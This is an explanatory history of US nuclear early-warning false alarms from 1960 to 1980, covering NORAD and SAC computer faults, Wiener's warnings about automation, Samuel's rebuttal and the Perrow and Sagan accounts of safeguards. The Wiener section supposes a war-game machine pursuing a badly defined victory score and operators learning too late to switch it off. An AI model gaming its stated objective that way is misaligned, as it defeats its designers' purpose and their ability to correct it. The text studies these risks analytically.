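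This weakened SAC's new check of NORAD's data against the sensors, because a mismatch was a less useful sign of a fault if computers could give different results while working properly. An error like that of June 1980 would still have stood out, since one source showed hundreds of missiles and the other showed none, but a smaller discrepancy would have been harder to interpret.

NORAD still used old minicomputers called NOVAs to carry data between its main processor and the screens on which officers saw warnings. The manufacturer had stopped servicing them and selling parts, so NORAD made its own parts and took others from retired machines. One processor ran the programs for missile warning, air defence and other work, and these programs had become so entangled that many software changes took 18 to 24 months.

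In 1982 the Pentagon told Congress that it would replace the computers by 1987. By 1985 it was telling GAO that the new equipment would not be ready before 1992, and Bowsher complained that the solution always seemed to be "a few years away". GAO itself had seen no urgency in 1981, a judgment that now looked too relaxed. It blamed the wider difficulties on the lack of an agreed statement of what the warning system had to do and of a complete plan for building it, so the delay did not prove the senators right about the purchasing rules. In 1986 GAO recommended replacing the obsolete parts as quickly as practicable and holding the Pentagon to its schedule.

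The Air Force combined five modernisation projects into one in 1989. That October, a Pentagon board approved $1.68 billion to complete it, according to GAO's *Modernization Costs for NORAD's Computers Understated*.

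## The fear of machines that are too fast and too literal

The inquiries of the 1980s looked for faults in the equipment and its management, but a broader criticism of computers in war was older than any of the alarms. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In May 1960, five months before the Thule alarm, he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960) warned that machines could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people.

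### Wiener's warnings

One danger Wiener saw was speed. He accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but understanding it might take them longer than the machine took to finish its work, so their criticism would come too late to be useful. In the same way, a driver may see a wall too late to brake before hitting it. Wiener wrote that if a machine handled data faster than its operators could follow, they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

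He was thinking both of machines that nobody could switch off and of operators who might be able to stop a machine but not know that they needed to. He compared these operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have the strength to stand but fall over because their brains get no reliable information about the position of their limbs.

The other danger was that a machine would do what its makers asked for rather than what they meant. Wiener imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum production, that makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt. He found the same pattern in stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it from his son's employer after the son is killed in a factory accident.

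Wiener's most serious example was a machine that decided when to start a nuclear war. Its designers could not train it on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games, which need a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" in a war the country did not survive.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that a war game gives one point for each enemy base destroyed and takes away *w* points for each of the player's own cities lost. Staying at peace scores zero. An all-out attack destroys 90 bases and costs 50 cities, so it scores

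90 − 50*w*

This is more than zero whenever *w* is less than 1.8. A machine that chooses the option with the higher score will attack if the designers set *w* at 1 and stay at peace if they set it at 2. If they leave their own cities out of the scoring, *w* is zero and attacking scores higher by a wide margin.

Learning from practice would not necessarily correct a bad definition of victory in a war game. In his book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener described how a program could learn to play checkers. It rated each possible move for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, multiplied each rating by a weight, and added the results. After a series of games it could change the weights, for example from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2, to favour the kinds of position that had led to wins. Suppose that one move has ratings of 3, 2 and 5, and another has 4, 1 and 3. With the old weights the first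 move scores higher, by 55 to 52, but with the new weights the second does, by 49 to 46. The program may now play in a way its programmer did not expect, but its definition of winning has not changed. If a war game defined victory badly, a machine could practise for years and only get better at meeting that definition.

Wiener also doubted that "failsafe" devices, then a popular idea for preventing accidental nuclear war, would be enough. Engineers can design a pump to drain itself instead of exploding, but only if they know beforehand that it might explode. He therefore thought such devices were of very little value against a danger nobody had recognised. He preferred to keep people involved throughout, so that they could compare each intermediate result with what they wanted and turn back. He said he would hate to ride in an automatically steered car on its first trial unless it had a handle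 for taking over.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program that Wiener discussed, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, nineteen days before the Thule alarm. His main argument, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine had no will and did not work by magic, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except in "an infrequent case of malfunctioning". If a machine seemed to have intentions, they were the programmer's, or they followed from the programmer's by rules the programmer had specified.

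Samuel's reply is a reasonable answer to the idea that computers will rebel. Wiener had partly invited the reply by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves and taking seriously the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate people. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) treats Wiener's article as a symbol of the decade's new thinking about people and machines, and describes later films such as *Colossus* (1970), in which an intelligent computer escapes control and enslaves humanity.

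But Wiener's two main dangers did not depend on a machine having a will. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner by following the programmer's instructions, which is consistent with everything Samuel said. Wiener replied in 1964 that a designer had, in one sense, built all of a machine's behaviour into it, but need not have foreseen it all. If Samuel had foreseen everything his program would do, he should have beaten it easily, but for a time it beat him fairly consistently.

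Samuel's explanation for those defeats also supports Wiener's argument about speed. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported Samuel's view that the program had no secret techniques and won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel could therefore have checked its analysis in principle, but not before the game was over.

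In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He had not changed his mind by March 1981, nine months after the last false alarm at NORAD, when he sent a mathematician in Pittsburgh comments on an earlier paper by Wiener (Samuel, 1981). He wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". Samuel did not mention the alarms, so it is unclear whether he had considered them. In a draft of the comments, he complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

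Human decisions contributed to the false alarms. People left the Moon out of the requirements for the Thule radar, tested software on live warning computers, and used an attack report to check a telephone line. Norbert Wiener would probably have blamed people too. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview published in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, he said that the danger came from human laziness and that machines would not declare war unless people created a system in which they could. But blaming people does not make the system safer, since people will also design and run the next one.

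### Three different claims

Three claims are easy to confuse in this argument, and they need different kinds of evidence:

- *Speed.* A machine's output leads to a harmful action before people can find and correct a mistake.
- *Literal goals.* A machine chooses whatever actions best meet its stated goal, even if they defeat the purpose behind it.
- *Literal data.* A machine processes any data that arrive in the right form, whether or not they are plausible.

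Wiener argued at length for the claims about speed and goals. He came closest to the claim about data in his interview with U.S. News & World Report, where he said that computers were very good with well-presented data but could not match people at handling data that "haven't yet jelled". The psychologist Ulric Neisser made a point that applies more directly to missile warning. According to Burck, Neisser said that people are supposed to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer reliably handles only the situations its programmer anticipated.

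The word "literalism" covers two kinds of behaviour, acting on false data as if it were true and pursuing a badly stated goal as written. A machine can do either one without the other.

### What the alarms add to the case

In 1962 David Johnson, an electrical engineer, and Arthur Kobler, a psychologist, published a response to Wiener in *Science*. They wanted computers to play a larger part in decisions, but with more caution. In Burck's summary, they worried that military computers would react so quickly that the people officially responsible for judgments would have no time to make them. Burck thought the article made a valid point, but objected that its warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation". That was not quite fair by 1964, since newspapers had reported the Thule alarm nearly four years earlier, and the alarms of 1979 and 1980 later provided much more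 experience.

The false alarms are good evidence that the warning computers took data literally. At Thule, the system raised its highest alarm over radar echoes from the Moon. In November 1979, NORAD's computers sent out a recorded test attack as a real one, apparently because the recording had no test tag and its message numbers were in order. In June 1980, SAC's equipment displayed an altered filler message as an attack by 200 missiles, and a screen in the Pentagon showed 220 as having already landed.

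In each case the equipment could check the form of the data but could do little or nothing to check whether they were true. Samuel's rule that nothing comes out unless somebody has put it in does not help much here, because the Moon's echoes and the recorded attack had both been put in, though nobody had intended the computers to report them as missiles. The June alarms came under his exception for malfunctions. Even an infrequent malfunction is much more serious in a system that tells officers to prepare for nuclear war than in a game of checkers.

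The alarms also support the claim about speed. For people to correct a mistake in time, the following must be true:

time to notice + time to decide + time to cancel < time until the action is done

On both days in June 1980, SAC sent crews to their bombers about two minutes after the first false missile count appeared. In the surviving timeline, NORAD's first correction came about a minute after that each time. In November 1979, fighters took off while officers were still checking the sensors. People corrected all these mistakes, but too late to stop the first response.

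Wiener's comparison with ataxia fits June 1980 especially well. NORAD's officers could stop the false warnings by turning off their output to the other command posts, and eventually did. But their own screens did not show what they were sending, so they lacked the information they needed to decide to turn it off.

His doubts about failsafe devices also apply here. The controls introduced after November 1979 protected against errors from test equipment, which NORAD had by then recognised as a danger, but not against a faulty chip. The line check was worse than an ordinary oversight, because its design made an attack report one of the most likely results of a small fault.

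Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, a sceptical look back at Wiener, concludes that his prophecies did not come true. This is correct about a computer starting a war, but his warning that operators would learn too late what their machines were doing had come at least partly true by 1980.

### How far the speed claim holds

SAC hurried mainly because a submarine's missiles had a short flight, not because the computers were fast. If the computers had taken longer to display a warning, the crews would have had less time to escape a real attack. Fast processing gave people more time to think if the missiles were real, but not enough time to check every warning before they had to begin protecting the bombers.

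People also decided to act. SAC's controller sounded the klaxon under standing instructions. In excerpts in History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship*, Johnson and Kobler warned of another kind of human error, in which an "aura of respectability" around a computer's output would tempt people to accept it without question. The June alarms are little evidence of that, since the controller did not have to believe the number on the screen before sounding the klaxon.

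The most important difference from Wiener's fear is that the crews' actions were reversible. Wiener was most concerned about machines that acted both quickly and irrevocably. A crew can start a bomber's engines quickly, but can also turn them off. The inequality above failed for the klaxon but held for anything that would have killed people, since nobody had consulted the President.

The margin could have been much smaller if leaders had been considering launch under attack. By Harold Brown's count, officers took almost six minutes to dismiss the November alarm, while coastal radars of the late 1960s could give as little as three minutes' warning of a submarine attack. A President who wanted to launch missiles before they were destroyed might have had to decide before the officers had finished checking. Wiener's argument about speed would apply fully in that situation, because a missile cannot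 be called back, but none of the alarms reached that point.

### How far the literal-data claim holds

The Moon alarm is the clearest example of a computer taking data literally. The equipment was working and the echoes were real, but anyone who knew that the Moon was rising in front of the radar could have suspected the cause. Even in this case, the lack of impact predictions was a clue to the mistake.

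The November alarm fits this fear less well. The recording was a realistic simulation of an attack, and a person who had seen only those messages might have believed them too. Officers rejected the warning mainly because satellites and radars showed no missiles. Common sense about the messages would have helped less than this second source of evidence, which a computer could also have checked if its designers had arranged it.

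In June 1980, a faulty chip at NORAD altered a message, and equipment at SAC then took the altered message literally. The chip fault was an ordinary breakdown, so only the failure at SAC supports the claim that the machines were too literal. A check value could have prevented that failure without any judgment about whether a report of 200 missiles was plausible.

Designers also had a reason not to make the computers reject implausible data. A rule that made SAC's display reject any count that rose from two to 200 in eighteen seconds would have stopped the first large false number on 3 June, but it might also have hidden a real attack in which many submarines fired together. Because a surprise attack is implausible almost by definition, it was sensible for the computers to pass on strange data and leave officers to judge them, provided that the officers had enough time and independent evidence.

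The Thule alarm was a failure to connect a computer properly to the real world. Writing about factories in 1981, Samuel thought that Wiener and most people in the early 1950s had underestimated how difficult this was, and that the difficulty had delayed the automatic factory.

### Why the alarms say little about literal goals

Wiener's war machine would have compared possible actions and chosen the one with the highest score. The warning computers used fixed rules to turn signals into tracks, counts and alarm levels. They were not programmed to win a war, and they controlled no weapons. Wiener distinguished learning machines from the simpler automatic devices that he thought were probably already in military use.

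The closest any of the alarms came to involving a literal goal was in November 1979, when the computers followed a rule that untagged messages took precedence over test messages. They followed the rule as written, and nobody wanted the result. As with the wish for £200, the instruction left out a condition that the people who wrote it had taken for granted.

But following a bad rule is different from pursuing a bad goal. The mistake in the tagging rule had no effect until somebody happened to play an untagged tape and a recorder happened to transmit it. A machine that searches for the highest score can find a mistake in its scoring without any such accident, because exploiting the mistake may score higher than anything its designers had in mind. It would then keep exploiting the mistake until somebody changed the scoring. The records of 1960, 1979 and 1980 show no warning computer behaving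 like this, and better chips or test procedures would not have made Wiener's war machine any safer.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener wrote that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States, the Soviet Union or both were considering using learning machines to choose the moment for a nuclear attack. He offered no evidence for this guess. During the American alarms, computers supplied the warnings, but the decision to attack remained with the President.

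## The case that human checks worked as intended

Harold Brown and Senators Hart and Goldwater agreed that the computers had failed. But they were judging a system that also included the officers who read the displays, and they thought those officers had corrected the machines each time before anything irreversible happened. They never set out the argument step by step, but their memoranda and report amount to this:

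1. A warning system this large will sometimes make errors.
2. Its designers therefore gave officers independent sources of information to compare.
3. In each alarm, the officers compared them and recognised the error within minutes.
4. The steps they took in the meantime protected the forces, and officers could reverse them.
5. Nobody asked the President to decide whether to retaliate.
6. The system as a whole therefore worked, although part of it failed.

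In the November 1979 report that Odom forwarded for Carter, Brown called the alarm a "freak incident" that had severely stressed the warning procedures. He was reassured because the design "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes" and had corrected the errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980, too, "in a real sense the total system worked properly". They wrote that the country depended on computers but was "not controlled by them", because trained people judged the data at every step and only those people could order a response. That June, according to the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie assured the Soviet ambassador that the "interposition of human judgment" would keep such an error from leading to war.

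The officers also had a good earlier record. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since BMEWS began operating in 1960, the latest in December 1976. Each time, the NORAD commander's formal assessment had been "no" confidence that an attack was under way. Brzezinski must have been counting only the more serious alarms, since NORAD later guessed that its computers and communications equipment produced two or three errors a year.

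The alert of 3 October 1979 is perhaps the best example of human checks working as intended. The duty officer in the Pentagon held off from making the wider call because there was no second radar track. By Odom's reading, the rules required that call, and a computer programmed with the same rules would have made it.

### Why a less sensitive system would be worse

Making the sensors harder to set off would reduce false alarms, but the sensors would also miss more real missiles. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missing launches and overwhelming officers with irrelevant data "a continuing problem".

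Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer scores each heat signature by how closely it resembles a missile. Harmless events score 0 on average and real launches score 3, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so any alarm threshold the designers choose will set off false alarms for some harmless events and miss some launches.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmless events that raise it | Real launches missed |
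|---|---|---|
| One sensor scores above 0.5 | 31% | 0.6% |
| One sensor scores above 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| One sensor scores above 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% |
| Two independent sensors both score above 1 | 2.5% | 4.5% |

With one sensor, the designers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A second sensor lets them reduce both. At a trigger of 1, each sensor gives a false alarm for about 16 per cent of harmless events, but both do so for only 16 per cent of those, or 2.5 per cent of the total. This advantage of dual phenomenology depends on the two sensors making their mistakes independently.

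The American system applied a similar idea in stages. A detection by a sensitive satellite could lead to a missile display conference, which took a few minutes of the duty officers' time. The officers wanted better evidence before they moved to a higher level, the threat assessment conference. They held thousands of missile display conferences in 1979 and early 1980, but only four threat assessment conferences.

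Sensitive sensors also make it easier to dismiss a false alarm. When a satellite detects nothing, that is weak evidence against an attack if it misses 31 per cent of launches but strong evidence if it misses only 0.6 per cent. The evidence is stronger still when a display shows hundreds of missiles. Forden thought that reassuring leaders in this way was more important than the warning satellites' better-known work of detecting Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War.

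This is a good defence of the thousands of routine conferences, but a weak one of the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. Those alarms came from a test recording and a faulty chip, not from oversensitive sensors. NORAD could guard against both errors without becoming more likely to miss a Soviet launch, and it later did so by adding a separate test facility and check values.

### Why the bombers moved early

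The senators wrote that sending the crews to their aircraft in June was "not an untoward move" but a prudent one, since the bombers would have had only a few minutes to escape. Brown told Carter on 13 June that SAC also took such precautions when no computer had failed. The Soviet Union test-launched about 50 to 60 missiles a year. Duty officers dismissed most of these launches quickly because the missiles were heading in a harmless direction, but a few looked worrying long enough for SAC to alert its crews or start engines.

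It can make sense to act on a warning that is very probably false. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is true, *F* the harm done by acting if it is false, and *M* the harm done by failing to act if it is true. Acting is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

or, rearranged, when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Starting bomber engines on a false alarm wastes fuel and sleep, but leaving the bombers on the ground in a real attack could lose most of them. If the second harm is 9,999 times as bad as the first, Strategic Air Command (SAC) should start the engines whenever the chance of an attack is above one in 10,000. SAC officers could therefore have a good reason to sound the klaxon on 3 June 1980 even if they thought the display was almost certainly wrong.

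The same rule can be applied to firing missiles. *F* is then the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *M* is the harm of losing weapons that the country could have used to retaliate. If *F* is nine times as large as *M*, the President should not fire unless the chance of an attack is above 90 per cent. If the bombers are ready to escape, the country could still retaliate after an attack, so waiting risks less harm. If this cuts *M* to a tenth, the required probability rises to almost 99 per cent. An early step that looks like preparation for war can therefore make it easier for a President to wait, because there is less pressure to use forces while the evidence is still poor for fear of losing them on the ground.

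Brown made a related comparison without using this arithmetic, saying that starting engines on the ground was a far smaller step than the airborne alert of 15 or 20 years earlier. Crews often practised the procedure in training, and he told Carter that it was not "even the beginning" of a retaliatory attack.

The bombers were only part of the force, however, and Minuteman missiles in their silos could not be moved out of the way. It was also uncertain whether anyone would be left to give the order. A few days after the second June alarm, Odom told Brzezinski in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that any outside inquiry would doubt that the country's leaders could survive a Soviet attack on the command system. He compared the American war plan to the German and Russian plans of 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun. He wanted forces and headquarters that could withstand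 a very large attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", instead of in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide.

Later defenders have treated this aim as already achieved. In the opinion column *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping land-based missiles, argues that American forces "are postured so we can always wait". He may be right about later policy, but in June 1980 Odom plainly did not believe that the forces could always wait.

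SAC's response to the alarms also weakens the case for moving the bombers on any sign of missiles. After 6 June, according to the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications*, SAC would not change its posture until NORAD reported at least medium confidence in its system or the sensors' direct data showed a threat. If SAC could wait for that evidence after the alarms, it could probably have waited for it before them. The senators reported the new rule without discussing what it implied about the old one. Their defence justifies preparing the bombers early, but they did not show that SAC had to do so before a duty officer had looked at a second display.

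### What the defenders conceded

In a November 1979 report to Carter, Brown admitted that "mistakes were made" in launching the fighters and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, and that the 427M computers still had faults. *National Security Policy*, a collection of Carter-era documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian, includes Carter's note on the report: "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately." David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, called the report an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and complained that nobody could work out from it what had happened. The defenders counted it a success that the alarm ended without involving the President, but Carter evidently did not think this excused the delay in telling him.

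In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, Brown told Carter that the June alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation "very serious". He still trusted the officers. The sensor indicators were on the same boards as the computer's missile counts, so the officers could see from the beginning that the sensors had detected nothing. But he worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

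Brown's fullest admission is in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), a memorandum to Carter dated 2 August. He listed three causes of the June alarms: the failed circuit, programs too weak to detect the errors, and the lack of a display showing NORAD's officers what they were sending out. If NORAD had corrected any one of them before 3 June, he wrote, the alarms would not have happened or the officers would have resolved them faster. He also warned that the 427M contained 552 circuit boards broadly similar to the failed one, all of commercial rather than military quality. If NORAD had been using the 427M that day and the same fault had returned, other command posts would very probably have received false messages again.

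These admissions limit how far the inevitability of error can excuse the June alarms. Brown himself identified three separate ways NORAD could have prevented them or cut them short. A team of outside experts agreed with him that nobody was likely to make so large a system completely failure-proof. That is reasonable, and hardly anyone disputed it, but it does not mean these particular alarms were inevitable.

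The senators were concerned that an "air of confusion" persisted after the alarm of 3 June, even once the officers had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack if false data had come just before it. They also doubted that anyone could write checklists for every situation, and wondered whether the officers' training had taught them when to follow a checklist and when to rely on their own judgment. They left these questions open. They wrote that false alerts would happen again and that the country would have to rely on the people running the system to recognise them.

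### Facts and judgments

The record supports much of this case. Officers rejected every alarm, nobody asked Carter to consider retaliation, and SAC's bombers did not leave their parking places in June 1980. Officers had direct lines from the satellites and used them. The claim that they recognised the errors "within minutes" is also well supported, though on 3 June NORAD took almost half an hour to say so formally.

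The claim that the safeguards would always work is a judgment, and Brown expressed it with varying confidence. On 7 June he told Carter that there were "enough safeguards" to prevent an attack based on false information. Six days later he wrote that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", but this was in a list of points he recommended for answering questions about the alarms. The outside experts were more careful, concluding that the June events "by themselves could not have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons", which leaves open what might have happened if something else had gone wrong at the same time.

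The officers' record does not prove "no chance" either. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, added to Brzezinski's seven, make ten false alarms, and officers correctly rejected all of them. If officers had a one-in-ten chance of misjudging each false alarm, they would still get ten in a row right about 35 per cent of the time. A single misjudgment would not have started a war, since the President would still have had to give the order, but ten cases are too few to show that officers could not make one.

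All ten alarms were false, so a commander who rejected every warning without looking at the evidence would also have had a perfect record. The officers did look at the evidence, and the documents show that they had good reasons for rejecting the later alarms. But the system also had to recognise a real attack, and false alarms could not show whether the officers would have recognised one in time.

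## The case that the safeguards were weaker than they looked

Brown and the senators judged the warning system mainly by how each alarm ended, while Scott Sagan looked more at how the alarms began and what the Air Force did afterwards. He thought the main danger was how the organisation designed its safeguards, tested them and explained their failures, and that a single bad computer or careless officer mattered much less. He based this argument on a general theory of accidents in dangerous industries.

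### Perrow's theory and its rival

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that small faults will sooner or later combine into a serious accident in any dangerous technology that has both *complex interactions* and *tight coupling*. A system has complex interactions if its parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling if one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in.

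He did not use "normal" to mean frequent. How We Learn Reading Room (2022), a blog that reproduces passages from the book, quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." He also thought that some such systems could be fixed. Better organisation and technical changes had apparently made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on hospital safety, goes further and says that accidents become more probable over time whatever anyone does.

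The November 1979 alarm fits the idea of complex interactions well. If the reconstruction in the USENIX slides is right, the alarm required an untagged tape, a recorder that transmitted unexpectedly, a break in a satellite circuit and a run of matching message numbers. None of these would have caused an alarm alone. Coupling was tight at SAC in June 1980, when crews were running to their bombers two minutes after the first false number. It was much looser after that, because any further step with the bombers required another order.

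Researchers at Berkeley, led by Todd La Porte, began a more hopeful line of work in the mid-1980s. They studied organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carrier crews, and called them high-reliability organisations. They attributed the good records to leaders who put safety first, backup equipment and staff, constant training, and a habit of learning from mistakes. They did not assume that the people involved were unusually rational. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's description of their belief that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

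Sagan contrasted the two theories in the first chapter of *The Limits of Safety* (1993), then compared them with the history of American nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because the weapons seemed to have an excellent safety record. Perrow himself had found the warning system fairly reassuring. According to Financial Cryptography (2004), a blog that reprinted extracts from an article about his book, he cited the system as an example of independent sources giving operators plenty of information, and observed that they dismissed most false alarms quickly. He still seems to have welcomed Sagan's less reassuring interpretation. In a review quoted by Princeton University Press, he wrote that Sagan had brought the theory "much closer to maturity".

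### Safeguards that caused failures

Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding warnings and backups. Perrow thought these additions made a system more complex and could therefore create new kinds of accident. Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

NORAD's line check did something similar on a smaller scale. It was meant to ensure that a real warning would get through, but it continually sent attack reports that one wrong digit could turn into false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NORAD sent one such message a second and the bad chip altered one in a million. At 86,400 messages a day, a false missile count would appear about every 12 days. If NORAD had used the attack format only for real warnings and occasional tests, the same chip might have gone years without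 producing a false attack warning.

The line check did expose a dangerous fault, since a bad chip that went unnoticed in June might have garbled a real warning later. But a message that reported only the state of the line could have exposed the same fault without sending crews to their bombers, and NORAD adopted such a message after the alarms. The problem was therefore the design of this safeguard, and it does not follow that adding safeguards must make matters worse.

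Two earlier incidents support Sagan's wider point about backups. Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started Accidental Nuclear War* recounts both, relying on Sagan's book wherever sources disagreed. On 24 November 1961, all communication between SAC and NORAD failed, which also cut SAC off from the BMEWS radars. The lines were supposed to follow independent routes, so officers thought the failure meant either an enemy attack or an extraordinary coincidence. SAC alerted its bases, and B-52 crews started their engines. A bomber already flying near Thule then radioed the BMEWS stations and reported that there had been no attack. All the lines in fact ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

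The mistake about independence matters a great deal. If each of *n* lines fails with probability *p* on a given day, and a shared station that carries them all fails with probability *s*, the chance of losing every line is roughly

*s* + *p*ⁿ

Suppose three lines run through one station, each line fails on one day in 1,000, and the station fails on one day in 10,000. All three lines would fail together on about one day in 10,000, and adding more lines through the same station would hardly help. Anyone who did not know about the station would expect to lose all three by accident on only one day in a billion.

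Officers who did not know about the station would also misinterpret the silence. If they put the chance of an attack that day at one in a million, they would think an attack 1,000 times more likely than an accidental failure. When the station is taken into account, an accident is about 100 times more likely than an attack. Officers who wrongly believe a backup is independent can therefore mistake the effects of an overheated motor for evidence of an attack.

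At the time of the other incident, in January 1968, the Air Force had a direct radio link to Thule, an alarm designed to detect a nuclear explosion there, and a B-52 nearby that could relay messages. On 21 January the bomber caught fire and crashed on the ice seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Phillips wrote that nobody could have guaranteed this with the weapons of the time. A nuclear explosion would have cut both radio links and set off the alarm, so all three would have falsely indicated a Soviet attack on Thule. Sagan gave the accident its own chapter. It is more frightening than the 1961 incident, but it is weaker evidence because no false warning occurred.

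After the attacks of September 2001, Sagan applied the same reasoning to nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, arguing that more guards might make the sites less secure.

### The cheap chip and the wrong tape

Sagan also accused defence officials of protecting the organisation by blaming a 46-cent chip or a man with the wrong tape. These explanations suggest a cheap fix, such as replacing the chip or disciplining the operator, whereas a separate facility for testing software cost $16 million.

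Some of the evidence supports him. The NORAD officers who briefed Senator Hart about the November alarm reported that they had avoided discussing the connection between the 427M and the standard military computers that GAO had criticised, according to the National Security Archive. In the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June 1980, Brown told Carter that officials would be "brutally honest internally" but had to carry out the repairs with "a minimum of publicity". Less than two weeks later, newspapers reported the price of the chip. A year later, DeLauer was still telling Brooks that the chip and a human error had caused the alarms.

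The charge is less fair when applied to what officials told each other. In August Brown gave Carter a list of causes that included weak programs and the missing display at NORAD. The Pentagon also mentioned "faulty message design" along with the chip, though this was less newsworthy. Brown said he wanted to avoid publicity because such incidents could weaken Soviet perceptions of American command and control. That is a different motive from shielding the Air Force, though he may have had both. The single-chip explanation still did some harm, because people who believed it had little reason to ask why NORAD was using attack reports to test its lines.

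### Success taken as proof

In November 1979 the State Department told the NATO allies that the procedures for judging the warning had been "effective, fast and correct". Phillips repeats a report that Senator Charles Percy, who was at NORAD that morning, described "absolute panic" there. The report is hearsay, and frightened officers can still do their jobs. But the fighters and the President's command aircraft had taken off by mistake, so calling the procedures "correct" was at least too generous.

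The best-known complaint about this attitude came from inside the State Department. In his memorandum of 16 November, Shulman objected to officials' complacency about false alerts and pointed out that an internal memorandum about the response to Brezhnev omitted the fact that such alerts were not rare. He was right about how common they were. Odom's note on the PARCS error shows that there were three threat assessment conferences in the first half of 1978, and another took place five weeks before the November alarm.

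Yet Shulman's draft reply to Brezhnev said the incident demonstrated that "the multiple safeguards we employ operate reliably". He could hardly have told a rival government that he was worried, but the draft shows how readily even a critic could present a failure as evidence that the safeguards worked.

William Perry sent Brown an internal memorandum on 7 March 1980, after test data had gone out as real on two consecutive days. The memorandum, held in the file of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, offered as "the good news" that the new test procedures would prevent any false alert. Perry did not think the work was finished and immediately sent a senior official to NORAD to look for further corrections. But he took the fact that officers had caught the errors as a sign that the precautions were sound. Within three months, a fault unrelated to testing led SAC crews to start their engines.

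A false alarm that officers stop is good evidence about the officers, but it is also evidence that every earlier protection has failed. Suppose that an error has to pass three technical checks before it reaches an officer. If all four protections catch 90 per cent of errors, the chance that an error passes the three technical checks and the officer then catches it is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0009

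If each catches only half, the chance is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625

The second figure is about 70 times as large as the first. An error that reached the officer is therefore a reason to think worse of the system as a whole, even if the officer stopped it. This conclusion would be weaker if the technical checks had stopped thousands of other errors, since even a good system would let a few through. NORAD could not have determined whether they had, because before June 1980 it did not even record the false messages its equipment sent out.

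### Whether NORAD learned

Sagan called his chapter on learning from these and other accidents "Learning by Trial and Terror". He thought NORAD learned slowly and narrowly from its mistakes, whereas high-reliability theorists would expect such an organisation to learn from them.

Test data had caused trouble long before 1979. On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. According to Phillips, they confused the two and told NORAD by telephone to expect an explosion near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. All of NORAD went on alert, but no explosion followed. Although people passed on the false report in 1962 and computers did in 1979, both alarms began because somebody was running a simulated attack on equipment that was also used to detect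 real ones. NORAD's staff understood this danger well enough to ask for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the organisation above them had not thought it worth the money.

NORAD restricted test connections after November, but test data still got out on 5 and 6 March 1980. On 5 March, two simulations at the new Pave Paws radar ran correctly before a third produced a target that the computer treated as real. Officers convened a conference a minute later. On 6 March, they convened one four minutes after the order to throw the switch in Australia. No forces moved on either day, whereas eleven aircraft had taken off in November, so NORAD had become better at recognising test data as false. The Archive calls Hartinger's confidence in his new safeguards "misplaced" because of the June alarms. That is a little unfair, as he had promised only that the November error would not happen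 again. The March errors, which came before his letter, are better evidence against him.

The June fault was in a different part of the system from the November fault, but both times messages in the form of an attack report were travelling through live equipment when there was no attack. If the investigators had spent part of the winter looking for every other place where this happened, they should have found the line check, which NORAD was sending all day. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was, and the investigators were busy trying to reproduce the recorder's failure. Still, they appear to have asked how to prevent the November accident in particular, which is the kind of narrow learning Sagan described.

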